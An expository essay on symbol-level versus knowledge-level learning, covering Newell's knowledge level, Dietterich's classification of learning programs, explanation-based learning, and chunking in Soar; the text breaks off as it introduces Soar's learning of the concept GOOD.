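# Symbol-level and knowledge-level learning in self-improving systems

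## Knowledge, symbols and compilation

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long used the word "learning" for two kinds of improvement in a computer system. A system learns at the symbol level when it becomes faster at working out things it could already work out, or needs less memory to do so, as when a person practises long division until a sum takes ten seconds instead of a minute. It learns at the knowledge level when it comes to know something it could not have worked out, however long it tried, as when a person reads in an atlas that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

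In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (1986) distinguished symbol-level from knowledge-level learning while reviewing the learning programs of the day. Some of these programs improved by compilation, which meant storing conclusions they had reached through long reasoning so that they could reach them again quickly. The distinction matters for self-improving systems because a system's own reasoning is the only material it never has to get from outside. If compiling that reasoning adds to what the system knows, the system can in some sense teach itself, but if it adds only speed, the system's improvement depends on how much it can do by being faster.

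### The knowledge level

The idea of a knowledge level comes from Allen Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which *AI Magazine* printed in 1981. Newell started from the levels at which computer engineers already describe a machine: electrons, then currents and voltages, then bits, then a program that works on symbols. Each level has its own medium and laws, and a programmer can do good work while knowing very little about the circuits. Newell hypothesized that one more level sits above the program, with knowledge as its medium.

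At the knowledge level, a system is an agent with goals, knowledge and a body that can perform actions. It has no further structure at this level. Its only law is the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will bring about one of its goals. People routinely reason about each other this way. In one of Newell's examples, "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars," the speaker predicts a repair without any theory of what goes on in the mechanic's head.

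Knowledge, on this account, is whatever an observer must ascribe to an agent for the principle of rationality to yield the agent's behaviour. Newell admitted that defining knowledge in terms of the behaviour it explains might look perverse. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, illustrates the definition with an agent named Garfield, who walks to the refrigerator, takes out a lasagna, a meat loaf and a carton of milk, and finishes all three. An observer can explain this by supposing that Garfield wants food and knows that refrigerators contain it, and can then predict how he will respond to a lasagna across the room. Other explanations also fit, however, since Garfield might instead believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. Nor can the observer use the principle to predict which of several refrigerators he will open first.

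Newell called knowledge "a competence-like notion, being a potential for generating action", and "potential" is the most important word in that description. A good chess player looking at a position knows whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it can do so next move, and whether it can if the bishop moves. An observer could not fix in advance where this list ends, so no finite data structure in the player's head can be the knowledge itself. The player instead has structures and processes that can produce the relevant item when it is needed.

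Those structures and processes make up the symbol level. Suppose two shop assistants sell apples at 35 pence each. One multiplies to work out each customer's total. The other reads it off a card that lists the price of every number of apples from one to twenty. They have little in common at the symbol level, since the first uses a single number and a procedure for multiplying, while the second uses a table and a procedure for looking things up. At the knowledge level they are the same. Both know that eleven apples cost £3.85 and want to charge the right amount, so an observer can predict what either will ask for without knowing which of them has the card.

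The multiplying assistant may never have sold eleven apples before. If we still credit her with knowing the price, we are applying a rule that Newell stated for agents whose knowledge takes the form of logical statements. Under this rule, an agent credited with some statements is also credited with everything that follows from them, however long the derivation. The set of everything that follows is called the deductive closure of the statements. Dietterich made the rule an explicit axiom and showed where predictions depend on it. In his example, a monkey is in a room with a chair, and bananas hang from the ceiling out of reach. The monkey wants the bananas, knows that it can push the chair, climb, grasp and eat, and knows that it could reach the bananas from the chair. This list doesn't include the knowledge that pushing, climbing and grasping, in that order, will let it eat the bananas.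 The axiom lets us credit the monkey with that conclusion too, and we need to do so before we can use the principle of rationality to predict what the monkey will do.

The axiom is harmless for monkeys but unrealistic for chess, where it implies that a player who knows the rules and the starting position would know the outcome of every possible game and never make a mistake. Newell knew that nobody draws all the consequences of what they know, but he kept the axiom because he regarded the knowledge level as only an approximation.

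Dietterich also states the rule in terms of possible worlds instead of sentences. An agent's knowledge is the set of worlds consistent with what it knows, so two sets of statements that allow the same worlds express the same knowledge. Reading that Canberra is Australia's capital rules out every world in which Sydney is the capital. Multiplying 11 by 35 to find the price of eleven apples doesn't rule out any worlds, because the apples already cost £3.85 in every world where the shop charges 35 pence each.

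### Explanation-based learning

Suppose the multiplying assistant writes out a card of her own. This is about the simplest form of compilation. Programmers call the computer version a cache, a memory of questions already answered, each paired with its answer. A cache helps only when exactly the same question is asked again. Explanation-based learning (EBL) avoids this limit by storing an answer with blanks in place of some of the particulars. It chooses which particulars to blank out by examining the reasoning that led to the answer.

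Ellman's (1987) survey *Explanation-Based Learning* introduces the idea with an example from the card game hearts, in which players try to avoid winning tricks that contain hearts. The leader has played the eight of hearts, and a student watches the teacher, who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, play the seven. The student can explain this choice because it is best to lose the trick and to get rid of high cards, and the seven is the teacher's highest heart that is sure to lose. The explanation does not depend on the score, the number of tricks already played or the spades in the teacher's hand. The student can therefore ignore those details and learn from this single example that, when a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card that is sure to lose it.

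Dietterich's review article *Machine Learning* gives a simple example of a program that solves equations in one unknown, y. The program starts with a domain theory, the facts and rules from which it builds its explanations. One rule lets it swap the two sides of an equation, and another lets it divide both sides by a number other than zero. Other rules define a constant expression as a single constant or a sum, difference, product or quotient of constant expressions. An equation counts as solved when y is alone on the left and a constant expression is on the right.

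Given 6 = 3y, the program reasons as follows.

1. Swap the sides, to get 3y = 6.
2. Check that 3 is not zero.
3. Divide both sides by 3, to get y = 6/3.
4. Look up that 6 is a constant, and infer that it is a constant expression.
5. Do the same for 3.
6. Infer that the quotient 6/3 is a constant expression.
7. Infer that y = 6/3 is a solution.

Since the fourth and fifth lines each use a fact and a rule, the whole derivation takes nine steps. The program records these steps, and the record amounts to a proof tree with the conclusion at its root. The leaves are the original equation and three facts about particular numbers: 6 is a constant, 3 is a constant, and 3 is not zero.

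EBL now cuts off the three facts. The rest of the tree consists of general rules, and those rules fit together just as well with a blank, V1, in the place of 6 and another, V2, in the place of 3. The multiplication sign has to stay, because the rule for dividing both sides works only on a product. What the three facts used to guarantee turns into a list of conditions to check, and the program stores this:

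*If V1 = V2 × y, with V1 and V2 constants and V2 not zero, then y = V1/V2.*

When the program is given 20 = 4y, it matches the equation against the stored rule and immediately gets y = 20/4. A cache that held only the answer to 6 = 3y would not have helped.

How much of the proof to cut away is a delicate choice. If the program had learned from an equation such as 4 + 2 = (5 − 2)y, the same pruning would have given it a rule that applies only to equations with a sum on the left and a difference multiplying y. One remedy is to compare the proofs from two examples and keep only the part they share. The program then gets a rule in which V1 and V2 can be any constant expressions. It will use this rule far more often, but will have more checking to do each time.

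*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) gave the procedure what became its standard form. It takes four inputs: a domain theory, a target concept (here, "solved equation"), a training example (6 = 3y), and a criterion for which conditions are quick enough to check when the rule is in use. In the next issue of the same journal, DeJong and Mooney (1986) replied in *Explanation-Based Learning* that this framework missed parts of what their group at Illinois was building. Ellman traces the basic idea to STRIPS, a 1972 robot planner that generalized its plans and kept them for reuse.

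Dietterich describes LEAP, a program that learned rules of circuit design by watching an expert. In one example, the expert builds a circuit for "(p1 or p2) and (p3 or p4)" from three NOR gates, each of which outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are false. LEAP proves from Boolean logic that the circuit is correct, generalizes the proof and stores a design rule. Because LEAP had Boolean logic from the start, a program could have derived the same rule without the expert. The training example steers the program towards a rule that is likely to be useful in real design work, out of the endlessly many it might derive.

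### Impasses and chunks in Soar

Work on Soar led to something very similar by a different route. Soar, which Newell helped build, is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memory, decision and learning mechanisms that can run agents for any task. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) explain its learning mechanism with the Eight Puzzle, a frame of nine cells that holds eight numbered tiles and one gap.

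Soar treats every task as a search. Starting from some state, it picks an operator (in this puzzle, sliding a tile into the gap) to reach the next state. Its long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. All the rules whose conditions match the current situation fire together to propose and rank operators. When one operator clearly ranks highest, Soar applies it.

Suppose the top row of the puzzle reads 2, 3, 1, the middle row reads gap, 8, 4, and the bottom row reads 7, 6, 5, and the first task is to bring the gap to the centre. Three tiles border the gap, so three moves are possible. No rule ranks them, which causes an impasse. Soar responds by creating a subgoal to find out which move is best. Inside the subgoal it can use all its ordinary machinery, and it starts by evaluating the move that slides the 8 to the left. It has no rule that scores a move directly either, so a second impasse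 leads to a deeper subgoal, in which Soar carries out the move on an imagined board. The move brings the gap to the centre, so Soar returns a preference for sliding the 8. This resolves the impasse, and Soar discards everything it built inside the subgoals except the results.

Before moving on, Soar turns each result into a chunk, a new rule that leads straight from the situation to the result. The chunk's conditions are the features of the situation that existed before the subgoal and that Soar's rules examined while working on it, and its action is the result. Variables replace the names of particular objects so that the chunk can fit other boards. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes how the present version finds the conditions by working backwards from the rule that produced the result. Anything that rule tested from outside the subgoal becomes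 a condition. If the rule tested something made inside the subgoal, Soar traces it back to the rule that made it, and repeats the process until only outside material remains. The next time a similar situation turns up, the chunk fires and the impasse doesn't happen.

Chunking in Soar does more than memorize by rote. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) points out that a chunk generalizes because it tests only the features that were relevant to the result. In tic-tac-toe and some puzzles, what Soar learned about one position carried over to its mirror images, even though Soar had no built-in concept of symmetry.

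How widely a chunk applies depends heavily on how Soar tracks the reasoning behind it. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of Soar's current manual, describes an arithmetic agent that stored 1,263 rules on version 9.4 but stores 8 on version 9.6. In the older version, each chunk kept the actual digits of the column it came from, so the agent stored separate rules for taking 7 from 0 and taking 8 from 0. Soar now records which values its reasoning depended on and replaces the others with variables.

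Chunking closely resembles EBL. Soar's record of the rules that fired in the subgoal serves as the proof, and tracing back through it discards whatever the result did not depend on. Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, called chunking "similar to but not the same as" explanation-based generalization. Ellman treats chunking as one of four views of EBL, and the manual's name for the current mechanism is "explanation-based behavior summarization". The clearest difference is what triggers learning. In the framework of Mitchell and colleagues, somebody supplies a target concept and an example, whereas Soar chunks whenever a subgoal returns a result, so its own impasses determine what it stores.

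The algebra program ends its session with a rule it did not have at the start. The rule is true and general, no programmer entered it, and it solves in one step equations that used to take nine. But it also follows from the rules the program started with, which would have produced the same answer to every equation the new rule covers, only a little more slowly. This raises the question of whether the program has learned anything.

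## Dietterich's view that compilation adds speed and no knowledge

The algebra program has learned by the definition that most machine-learning researchers accepted in the early 1980s. Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist, proposed in 1983 that a system learns when it changes adaptively and so handles a task, or others of the same kind, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". The program now solves 20 = 4y by applying one rule, where it used to need nine steps.

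Dietterich was dissatisfied with Simon's definition of learning as improved performance. It doesn't distinguish a program that gets faster from one that finds something out, since it counts both as learning. It also leaves out learning that serves no particular task. Someone who reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia and never uses the fact has not improved at anything, but she has surely learned something. Simon himself called the definition "only partially satisfactory". In 1986 Dietterich described defining learning by performance as "a maneuver to avoid talking about knowledge". Newell's knowledge level made this maneuver unnecessary, so Dietterich could say that "one kind of learning is the acquisition of knowledge". Getting faster was another kind, and he held that explanation-based learning and chunking provide only speed.

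### What counts as gaining knowledge

Dietterich defined knowledge-level learning by comparing a system with its earlier self. Suppose an observer credits the system with knowledge K1 at one time and with knowledge K2 at a later time. The system has learned at the knowledge level if K2 exceeds K1, which requires two things:

- From K2, the system can settle as true or false every sentence that it could settle from K1.
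- From K2, it can also settle at least one sentence that it could not settle from K1.

These conditions allow a system to correct its mistakes, because it may now settle as false a sentence that it used to settle as true. But correction alone does not count as knowledge-level learning. Suppose a woman believed that Sydney was Australia's capital and now believes that Canberra is. She already had a view on whether each city was the capital, so she must also form a view where she had none, for instance about how far Canberra is from the sea. Forgetting does not count either, nor does trading one body of knowledge for another.

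To apply the definition, an observer has to decide what the system knows at each time. In 1986 Dietterich, like Newell, credited a system with the deductive closure of its knowledge. He later rewrote the whole analysis as the chapter *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, hoping to remove some of the "imprecision and confusion" of the first version. *Publications by Thomas G. Dietterich* lists a technical report with almost the same title under 1986, but the chapter cites conference papers from 1987, so it must date from that year or later.

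Dietterich's main correction was a new test of what a system knows, which he called computational closure. He imagines giving the system unlimited time and memory before it chooses an action, then credits it with whatever knowledge would make its choices rational. Nobody can run this test, but someone who reads the program's code can often tell whether extra time would change what the program does. Paul Rosenbloom, one of the developers of Soar, was among those who helped him develop the test.

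He adopted such a generous test because he thought observers tend to credit systems with too little knowledge. An observer sees only a small sample of what a system can do, and the system had to choose each of those actions before it had worked out everything relevant to the choice.

Deductive closure depends on what follows from a set of statements, whereas computational closure depends on what a particular system's procedures would eventually reach. Suppose the shop assistant with the printed card, which stops at twenty apples, cannot do arithmetic. She may well agree that apples cost 35 pence each, which implies that twenty-one apples cost £7.35. But she could never find that price by reading the card, so by the computational test she doesn't know it, while her colleague who can multiply does. Newell had already used "know" in this way. One of his examples was a chess program that can't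 avoid a tie because it doesn't know about the repetition of positions. More searching would not help, because nothing in the program takes repetition into account.

The rewrite also relaxed the comparison between K1 and K2. A system now learns at the knowledge level if its knowledge, as determined by the new test, changes over time. Dietterich prefers the later knowledge to be larger but no longer requires it, so a program that only forgot something would meet the literal definition.

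### Three classes of learning program

Dietterich sorts learning programs by whether their knowledge changes and by whether an observer could use the principle of rationality to predict their behaviour from their knowledge, goals and inputs, without looking at how they work inside.

LEX, a program by Mitchell, Utgoff and Banerji, does symbolic integration, which means finding a formula whose rate of change is a given formula. It starts with standard operators, such as integration by parts and moving a constant outside the integral, but has no guidance about which to use. It tries every operator, then every sequence of two, and so on until it finds a solution. After each success, LEX reviews its search. It treats steps on the path to the solution as examples of when to use an operator, and steps that led nowhere as examples of when not to. It generalizes from these examples to build heuristics,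 or rules of thumb. For example, a heuristic might reserve a certain operator for products in which one factor is a transcendental function, such as a sine or a logarithm.

The heuristics make LEX faster but do not change its knowledge, because LEX could have solved every solvable integral from the start, given enough time and memory. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning, which he defines as an improvement in computational performance that does not change the knowledge-level description. The classification depends on the effect of the learning, not the method. LEX is a symbol-level learner even though it generalizes from examples, which is how programs normally acquire new knowledge. Its successor, LEX2, deduced heuristics instead, which Dietterich thought was possible because LEX already knew how to integrate.

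His next program is a database that can draw logical conclusions. People don't usually call such a database a learning system, but it fits the definition. Suppose a user types in that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. The database answers yes when asked whether Socrates is mortal, but no when asked whether Homer is. Here "no" means only that it cannot find a proof. Unlimited time would not help, because nothing in the database implies that Homer is a man. Once the user types in that Homer is a man, the database answers that Homer is mortal too.

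The database has therefore gained knowledge, and an observer who knew its contents and saw what the user typed could have predicted every answer. This is deductive knowledge-level learning. Dietterich observes that we can equally regard such a program as a symbol-level learner that also receives information from outside. All the new information comes from the user, and the program only deduces what the new fact implies when combined with the old ones.

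Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learns from labelled examples how to sort objects into classes. It stores what it learns as a decision tree, a branching series of questions about an object's features. Suppose the classes are "pretty" and "ugly", and the features are colour (red or black), size (small or large) and shape (circle or square). The first example is a small red square, labelled pretty. ID3 builds the smallest tree that fits, which contains no questions and classifies everything as pretty, including a large black circle that was not among the examples. The second example is a large black square, labelled ugly. To separate the two examples, ID3 adds a question about colour, with red objects classified as pretty and black ones as ugly. This changes the classification of the large black circle from pretty to ugly.

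The two examples do not imply this rule. ID3 could have tested size instead and produced the rule that small things are pretty and large things ugly. The two rules disagree about a small black circle, and the examples do not determine which is right. An observer can predict that ID3 will test colour only by examining how the program builds its trees, which means leaving the knowledge level for the symbol level. Dietterich calls this nondeductive knowledge-level learning. The program has gained knowledge by an inductive leap, a conclusion that goes beyond both its evidence and its earlier knowledge.

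The leap is hard to explain away by crediting ID3 with hidden beliefs from the start. If it had believed all along that either everything is pretty or everything is ugly, it could have deduced from the first example that everything is pretty. But the second example refutes that belief, so the observer would have to think of another. In his 1986 paper, Dietterich applied the same thought to AQ11, an inductive program that had worked out rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants. Describing its success as deduction would require saying that AQ11 had beliefs about soybeans before it saw any, and a different set of beliefs for every other subject to which people applied it, which he thought absurd.

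Dietterich also conjectured that nobody could translate the preferences guiding such programs, such as a preference for simple descriptions, into a single fixed set of beliefs about the world. He had no proof, and he reported an exception that Benjamin Grosof had pointed out. If a program considers only finitely many rules, we can credit it with the belief that one of them is true. Examples then eliminate candidates by logic alone until one is left. He regarded this as a very special case, since most interesting programs choose among infinitely many rules.

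The names of the classes changed over the years. The rewritten chapter uses the terms "determined" and "non-determined" knowledge-level learning because its test changed from whether logic can describe the program to whether an observer can predict it. In his 1990 review article, Dietterich used the plainer terms "speed-up learning", "learning by being told" and "inductive learning".

### The argument from unlimited time

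Dietterich's example of explanation-based learning is a program that Mitchell and colleagues had described in their account of explanation-based generalization. The program decides whether one object can safely be stacked on another. Its domain theory defines safety, but in a form that is slow to apply. Suppose two objects, *a* and *b*, have volumes of 3 and 5 and densities of 2 and 4 respectively. Multiplying volume by density gives weights of 6 and 20, so *a* is lighter, and the program can prove that *a* may safely go on *b*. It then generalizes the proof and stores the rule that *x* can safely go on *y* if *x*'s volume times its density is less than *y*'s volume times its density.

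The argument that the program has gained no knowledge runs as follows.

1. What a system would do with unlimited time and memory determines what it knows.
2. Before it sees any example, the program could, with unlimited time and memory, reach a verdict on any two objects by reasoning from its domain theory.
3. Every rule that the program stores follows from that domain theory, so a stored rule never alters a verdict and only reduces the work of reaching it.
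4. With unlimited time and memory, therefore, the program would give the same verdicts after learning as before.
5. The program therefore knows exactly what it knew before.

The training example does not change this conclusion, because in being told that *a* can safely go on *b*, the program is told something it could have proved for itself. The database, by contrast, could never have proved that Homer was a man.

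The second and third premises describe how the program works, and anyone can check them by reading its code. They might be false of a different program. Suppose a program abandons every proof after a hundred steps, however much time it has. A stored rule could shorten a long proof to fit within the limit, and the program would then give a verdict it could never have reached before. Dietterich would probably reply that his test ignores an implementation's computational limitations, and that the hundred-step limit is one of them. That reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to decide which features of a program are mere limitations and which are part of what the program is.

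The argument depends most on its first premise, which is a decision about how to use the word "know". No experiment on a program could confirm or refute it. If we credited a system only with what it can work out within a minute, a stored rule that cut the work on some problem from an hour to a second would add to the system's knowledge, even if the second and third premises were true. Dietterich accepts in his review that whether a speedup counts as learning depends on how knowledge is defined. He also accepts that his own definition has the "unfortunate consequence" of crediting any program that knows the rules of chess with knowing the best strategy.

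He preferred it anyway, and the chapter suggests a practical reason. A knowledge-level description works as a specification, which states what a program should do but not how. Symbol-level learning then amounts to "correctness-preserving program improvement", and researchers can judge any method of compilation by whether the program still meets its specification and how much time the method saves. This also connects compilation with the older study of how to rewrite slow programs as fast ones, from which Dietterich had sketched a general theory of symbol-level learning in 1986. An inductive program has no such specification, because nothing in its earlier knowledge determines what it ought to conclude, so researchers should judge it by whether its conclusions are right.

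The argument applies only to rules that a system has derived from what it already knew, and a rule that looks like a shortcut may not have been derived that way. For example, a doctor may order a certain blood test first whenever a patient has a certain set of symptoms. If she worked this out from the costs of the tests, the probabilities of the diseases and the wishes of her patients, the habit saves her from repeating the calculation. But she may have picked it up on the wards, without knowing the probabilities that would justify it. In *Learning and Reasoning*, Dietterich (2003) makes a similar point about policies, which map situations directly to actions. In many applications, a system has policies that it could not infer from the rest of its knowledge, even though we can think of a policy as the stored result of reasoning from first principles.

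LEAP, the circuit-design program, shows how easily the two kinds of learning can mix. It could have proved from the start that each of the expert's steps was legal. But when it designs its own circuits, it prefers steps it has seen the expert take over others that are equally legal. It could produce every legal design before learning, and now produces only those it takes to be good. By Dietterich's test its knowledge has changed, and no observer could have deduced the change, since it doesn't follow from Boolean logic that experts make good choices. He therefore classes LEAP as a nondeductive learner, but he doesn't attribute this to explanation-based learning, because the inductive leap lies entirely in the preference for the expert's steps.

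### "Justified generalization"

Early supporters of explanation-based learning recommended it as a remedy for the weakness of induction. They said that an inductive program such as ID3 guesses, whereas a program that explains its examples can justify its generalizations. Ellman gives the standard definition, that a generalization is justified if it follows logically from the system's background knowledge together with its training examples. He also presents explanation-based learning as an attempt to solve the problem of bias, or what should guide a learner in choosing among the many rules that fit its examples, which makes it a competitor to induction.

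Dietterich considered this comparison misdirected. An explanation-based program's generalizations are justified because it already knows the right answer, which a program trying to acquire knowledge from outside does not. Similarly, a shop assistant who writes out a card of her own prices will never make the kind of mistake a colleague may make when guessing a rival shop's prices from two receipts. That is no reason to recommend her method to him, since it cannot tell him anything about the rival shop.

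This is a good reply to the claim that explanation can replace induction, but it goes slightly too far as a general account of justification. Under Ellman's definition, a justified generalization may follow from the background knowledge and the examples together without following from the background knowledge alone. Suppose ID3 started with the premise that objects alike in colour, size and shape are also alike in prettiness. Stuart Russell had proposed premises of this form as starting knowledge for inductive programs, and Dietterich discusses the idea. Given one small red square that is pretty, the program could then prove that all small red squares are pretty. This generalization is fully justified, and it is new because the program could not have reached it without the example. In Dietterich's own scheme, this is deductive knowledge-level learning, the same class as the database.

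Such cases do little to help the supporters of explanation-based learning. The belief about likeness implies nothing about large black circles, so the program would still have to guess about any combination of features it had not seen. And in the explanation-based programs Dietterich was discussing, the domain theory already implied the examples, so the examples contributed nothing to the proof.

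Dietterich also repeats Richard Keller's complaint that supporters assumed a rule stated in terms that are quick to check would make a program faster. For example, after integrating 5x, LEX2 produces a rule to move the constant outside the integral whenever it integrates a constant times a function. On the integral of 0x², the rule makes the program integrate x², when it could have recognized that the whole expression is zero.

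### Where the system ends

Dietterich's classification of LEX may seem surprising, because part of LEX generalizes from examples much as ID3 does. He addresses this by asking what happens when we draw the system's boundary elsewhere.

If we draw the system boundary around only the part of LEX that builds and stores heuristics, the inputs are examples from the search for a solution, and the outputs are judgements about whether to use a given operator on a given problem. Before LEX has practised, this part cannot make any such judgements, however long it runs. Afterwards it can, so it has learned at the knowledge level. But LEX as a whole doesn't output these judgements. It outputs only the solution to an integral, which it could already produce before practising. Dietterich describes LEX as converting knowledge held by the problem solver into knowledge held in the heuristics, while the total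 stays the same. He treats a chess grandmaster's years of study in the same way.

Moving the boundary outwards or inwards gives strange results. If we draw it around the entire universe, and nothing exists outside, no information can come in. Dietterich argues in the rewritten chapter that a system without input cannot learn at the knowledge level, a claim he had not accepted for every kind of system in 1986. If so, the universe as a whole seems never to gain any knowledge. He thinks this is probably right, but adds that the exercise is pointless because there are no outputs to observe either. If we instead draw the boundary around a small enough part, almost anything learns at the knowledge level. A single unit of computer memory does, because its output depends on what somebody has stored in it.

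The same event can count as a gain in knowledge or only in speed, depending on where we draw the system's boundary. Dietterich's view is that this doesn't make the distinction arbitrary, because moving the boundary changes the question. The boundary determines which behaviour an observer can see, and therefore which task the system is performing. The heuristics module's task is to recommend operators, while LEX's task is to solve integrals. Practice can therefore give the module an ability it lacked while only making LEX faster at something it could already do. Once we have specified the system, how it works determines whether it has gained knowledge.

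He also points out that widening the boundary does not automatically turn gains in knowledge into speedups. If any part of a system receives information from outside, and that information affects what the whole system would do with unlimited time, the gain will also be visible from outside. If we draw the boundary around the database and the computer it runs on, the fact about Homer still comes from outside. If we also include the person at the keyboard, who already knew the fact, it only moves from one part of the system to another. The boundary's size matters only because a larger boundary is more likely to include the source of the information.

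This seems to me the right answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it comes at a price.

Whether a system has gained knowledge depends on where we draw its boundary, so two people who disagree about a program may have different boundaries in mind. The claim that a program "taught itself" something is especially ambiguous, because it may refer to the whole program or to one module that received information from the rest.

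### Why chunking alone guarantees only speed

Soar's developers were looking for a general learning mechanism and believed that chunking might be one. Dietterich replied that a mechanism can be general in two senses. The first is that programmers can build it into many different problem-solving systems. Chunking is general in this sense because it requires very little of the system around it. The second is that it gives a system every kind of learning, including both kinds of knowledge-level learning. Dietterich argued that chunking is not general in this second sense.

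Dietterich supports this view by applying the argument about safe stacking to Soar. Chunking is a form of generalized caching. The chunk that Soar stores for sliding the 8 in the Eight Puzzle speeds up a computation that Soar would have carried out anyway. Because the chunk generalizes, it also speeds up computations on new boards, but Soar could have worked out the right move on those boards without it.

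Dietterich says that chunking guarantees only symbol-level learning, but he does not deny that a system with chunking can gain knowledge. He cites 1987 work by Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell in which Soar gained knowledge from its environment and processed it so that chunking stored it in long-term memory. Soar could then use that knowledge on later problems, so this is deductive knowledge-level learning, like that of the database.

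Dietterich called chunking "a good building block". He thought that some further simple mechanism might let Soar express inductive preferences, which chunking could then turn into nondeductive learning. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) later adopted his terms and presented Soar's induction from multiple examples as a compelling case of nondeductive knowledge-level learning.

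## The Soar group's view that chunking can store new knowledge

In the 1980s chunking was Soar's only way of learning, so if it could only make Soar faster, Soar could never retain anything people told it. Steier and colleagues report that the Soar group had adopted, "at first tentatively", the hypothesis that chunking is sufficient for all learning. The group had not tested this hypothesis deliberately, because it knew of no classification of learning good enough to test it against. Most of the group's evidence concerned speed, and some people doubted that a mechanism that summarizes a system's own experience could ever acquire a fact.

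In *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell (1987) tried to answer that doubt by giving Soar two simple memory tasks, recognition and recall, with chunking as its only means of learning.

### Remembering "gaf"

In both tasks, Soar first sees a list of items, such as strings of letters. In the recognition task, it then sees one more item and has to say whether that item was on the list. In the recall task, it sees nothing more and has to produce as many items from the list as it can without adding others. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird explain the method with the nonsense string "gaf" in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (1989).

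Recognition is the easier task. When "gaf" first appears, Soar examines it in a subgoal and returns a note that the string has occurred. Chunking turns this into a rule that adds the same note whenever "gaf" is present. When "gaf" appears again, the rule fires and Soar recognizes it.

This rule cannot recall the string because it fires only when the string has already been supplied. Recall needs a rule that has "gaf" in its action but not among its conditions. If Soar copied the string inside a subgoal and returned the copy, the new chunk would still have the original string among its conditions, because a chunk's conditions are whatever the result depended on. The rule would be "if 'gaf' is present, produce 'gaf'". Soar's developers called this the data chunking problem.

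The Soar group solved this problem by having Soar rebuild the string from parts it already had. Soar starts with the ability to produce each of the 26 letters, so it can spell any of the 17,576 three-letter strings. To store "gaf", it produces a *g*, an *a* and an *f* inside a subgoal and joins them. The letters come from Soar's own memory, so the new string does not depend on the one it saw, and the chunk can produce "gaf" long after the list is gone.

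Soar still needs a way to build "gaf" rather than one of the other 17,575 strings. It uses the string it saw to rank the letters it might try next. Chunking does not trace back through such rankings, because they affect how quickly Soar reaches a result but not whether the result is correct. Soar stops when it builds a string that its recognition rule marks as having occurred and that no recall rule yet produces. If it instead compared the string it built directly with the one it saw, the comparison would put "gaf" back into the chunk's conditions.

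Soar learned that "gaf" was on the list. It could spell "gaf" from the start, but before the list appeared it could not have found out which strings the list would contain, however long it spent joining letters. By Dietterich's test of unlimited time, it has therefore gained knowledge.

To recall the list, Soar has to separate the strings it has learned from those it could merely spell. It lets its recall rules fire until no more will fire. It then reaches an impasse, which it treats as the signal to stop. This assumes that Soar has experienced whatever its rules retrieve directly and has not experienced what it would have to search for. Rosenbloom and colleagues warn that such assumptions can fail. A system that sees a large ball, and later a green ball in a similar setting, might wrongly conclude that it has seen a large green ball.

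The Soar group also used chunking to store facts, such as that Fred is a cat and Fido is a dog. A rule with no conditions would retrieve its fact constantly, so Soar needed a way to retrieve only the relevant facts. When Soar first receives the name Fido, it retrieves Fred, the closest match in its memory. It then searches for a difference between the two names, selects the third letter, and stores a rule that moves on from Fred to Fido when the third letter is a *d*.

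Soar's developers admitted that, starting from scratch, they would probably not have designed a memory for events this way, and that Soar had to go through "a number of contortions" to acquire facts. But they were reluctant to add a simple instruction to store whatever Soar perceives. They argued that if they had done so earlier, they would not have discovered that Soar can store only what it can rebuild, and so has to break everything it remembers into parts, even if those parts are only letters.

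### Generating a statement and believing it

Soar could spell every string on the list by joining letters, but this ability gave it no evidence that any of them was on the list. In *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, Rosenbloom and Aasman base a general account on this difference, distinguishing between the statements a system can generate from its domain theory and those it believes.

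In 1988 several researchers pointed out that explanation-based learning does not logically need its training examples. Partial evaluation, which carries out parts of a program's reasoning in advance, could get rules at least as general from the domain theory alone. In answering this criticism, Rosenbloom and Aasman accepted it for the usual kind of domain theory, in which the system fully believes every fact and rule. Storing a conclusion from such a theory cannot make the system believe it more. But they thought the critics had overlooked domain theories that include statements the system does not yet believe.

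Suppose a system believes that dolphins are fish, and somebody tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The system can generate the statements that dolphins are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, which together would explain the fact about Fred. It could have constructed this explanation earlier, but would have had little reason to believe it. The fact about Fred gives it a reason, so it can now store a rule from the explanation as a belief. Partial evaluation could have produced the same rule, but would not have given the system this reason to believe it.

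The fact about Fred supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Birds are warm-blooded too, so if the system could also generate the statement that dolphins are birds, the fact would fit that explanation equally well. Rosenbloom and Aasman therefore require a domain theory that yields only plausible explanations. The method depends heavily on this requirement, because whoever builds the domain theory has to make sure it generates the statement that dolphins are mammals and not that they are birds.

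In the Soar group's limiting case, the system starts with a generator that can produce every possible piece of knowledge, but the system believes none of it. Each example filters the explanations, leaving only those the system should believe. They write that such a system could learn anything, given suitable examples.

In Newell's sense the system knows nothing about the world, although in another sense its generator already contains all knowledge. The generator produces "dolphins are fish" as readily as "dolphins are not fish", so it does not rule out any possible world. What the system learns depends on the filter, as it does when a program checks a language model's output. Rosenbloom and Aasman's filter consists of examples from outside the system.

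Soar implements this without attaching a degree of belief to each statement. Inside the subgoal, it works in a space where it can generate any structure without treating it as true. The chunk becomes available in the space outside the subgoal, where Soar treats whatever it retrieves as true, so storing a structure is enough to make Soar accept it. The parts in the generator need not be true or false themselves. For example, Soar can build a statement from letters such as *d*.

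### Learning the concept GOOD

Remembering "gaf" is rote learning. To show that chunking could also support induction, Rosenbloom and Aasman had Soar learn a concept named GOOD. Each object has a mobility, a shape and a size, and each value belongs to wider classes. For instance, a wheeled object is mobile, and a square is a regular polygon. The class "any" includes every value. A definition of GOOD names one class for each attribute, and Soar has to find the definition "mobile, any shape, any size".

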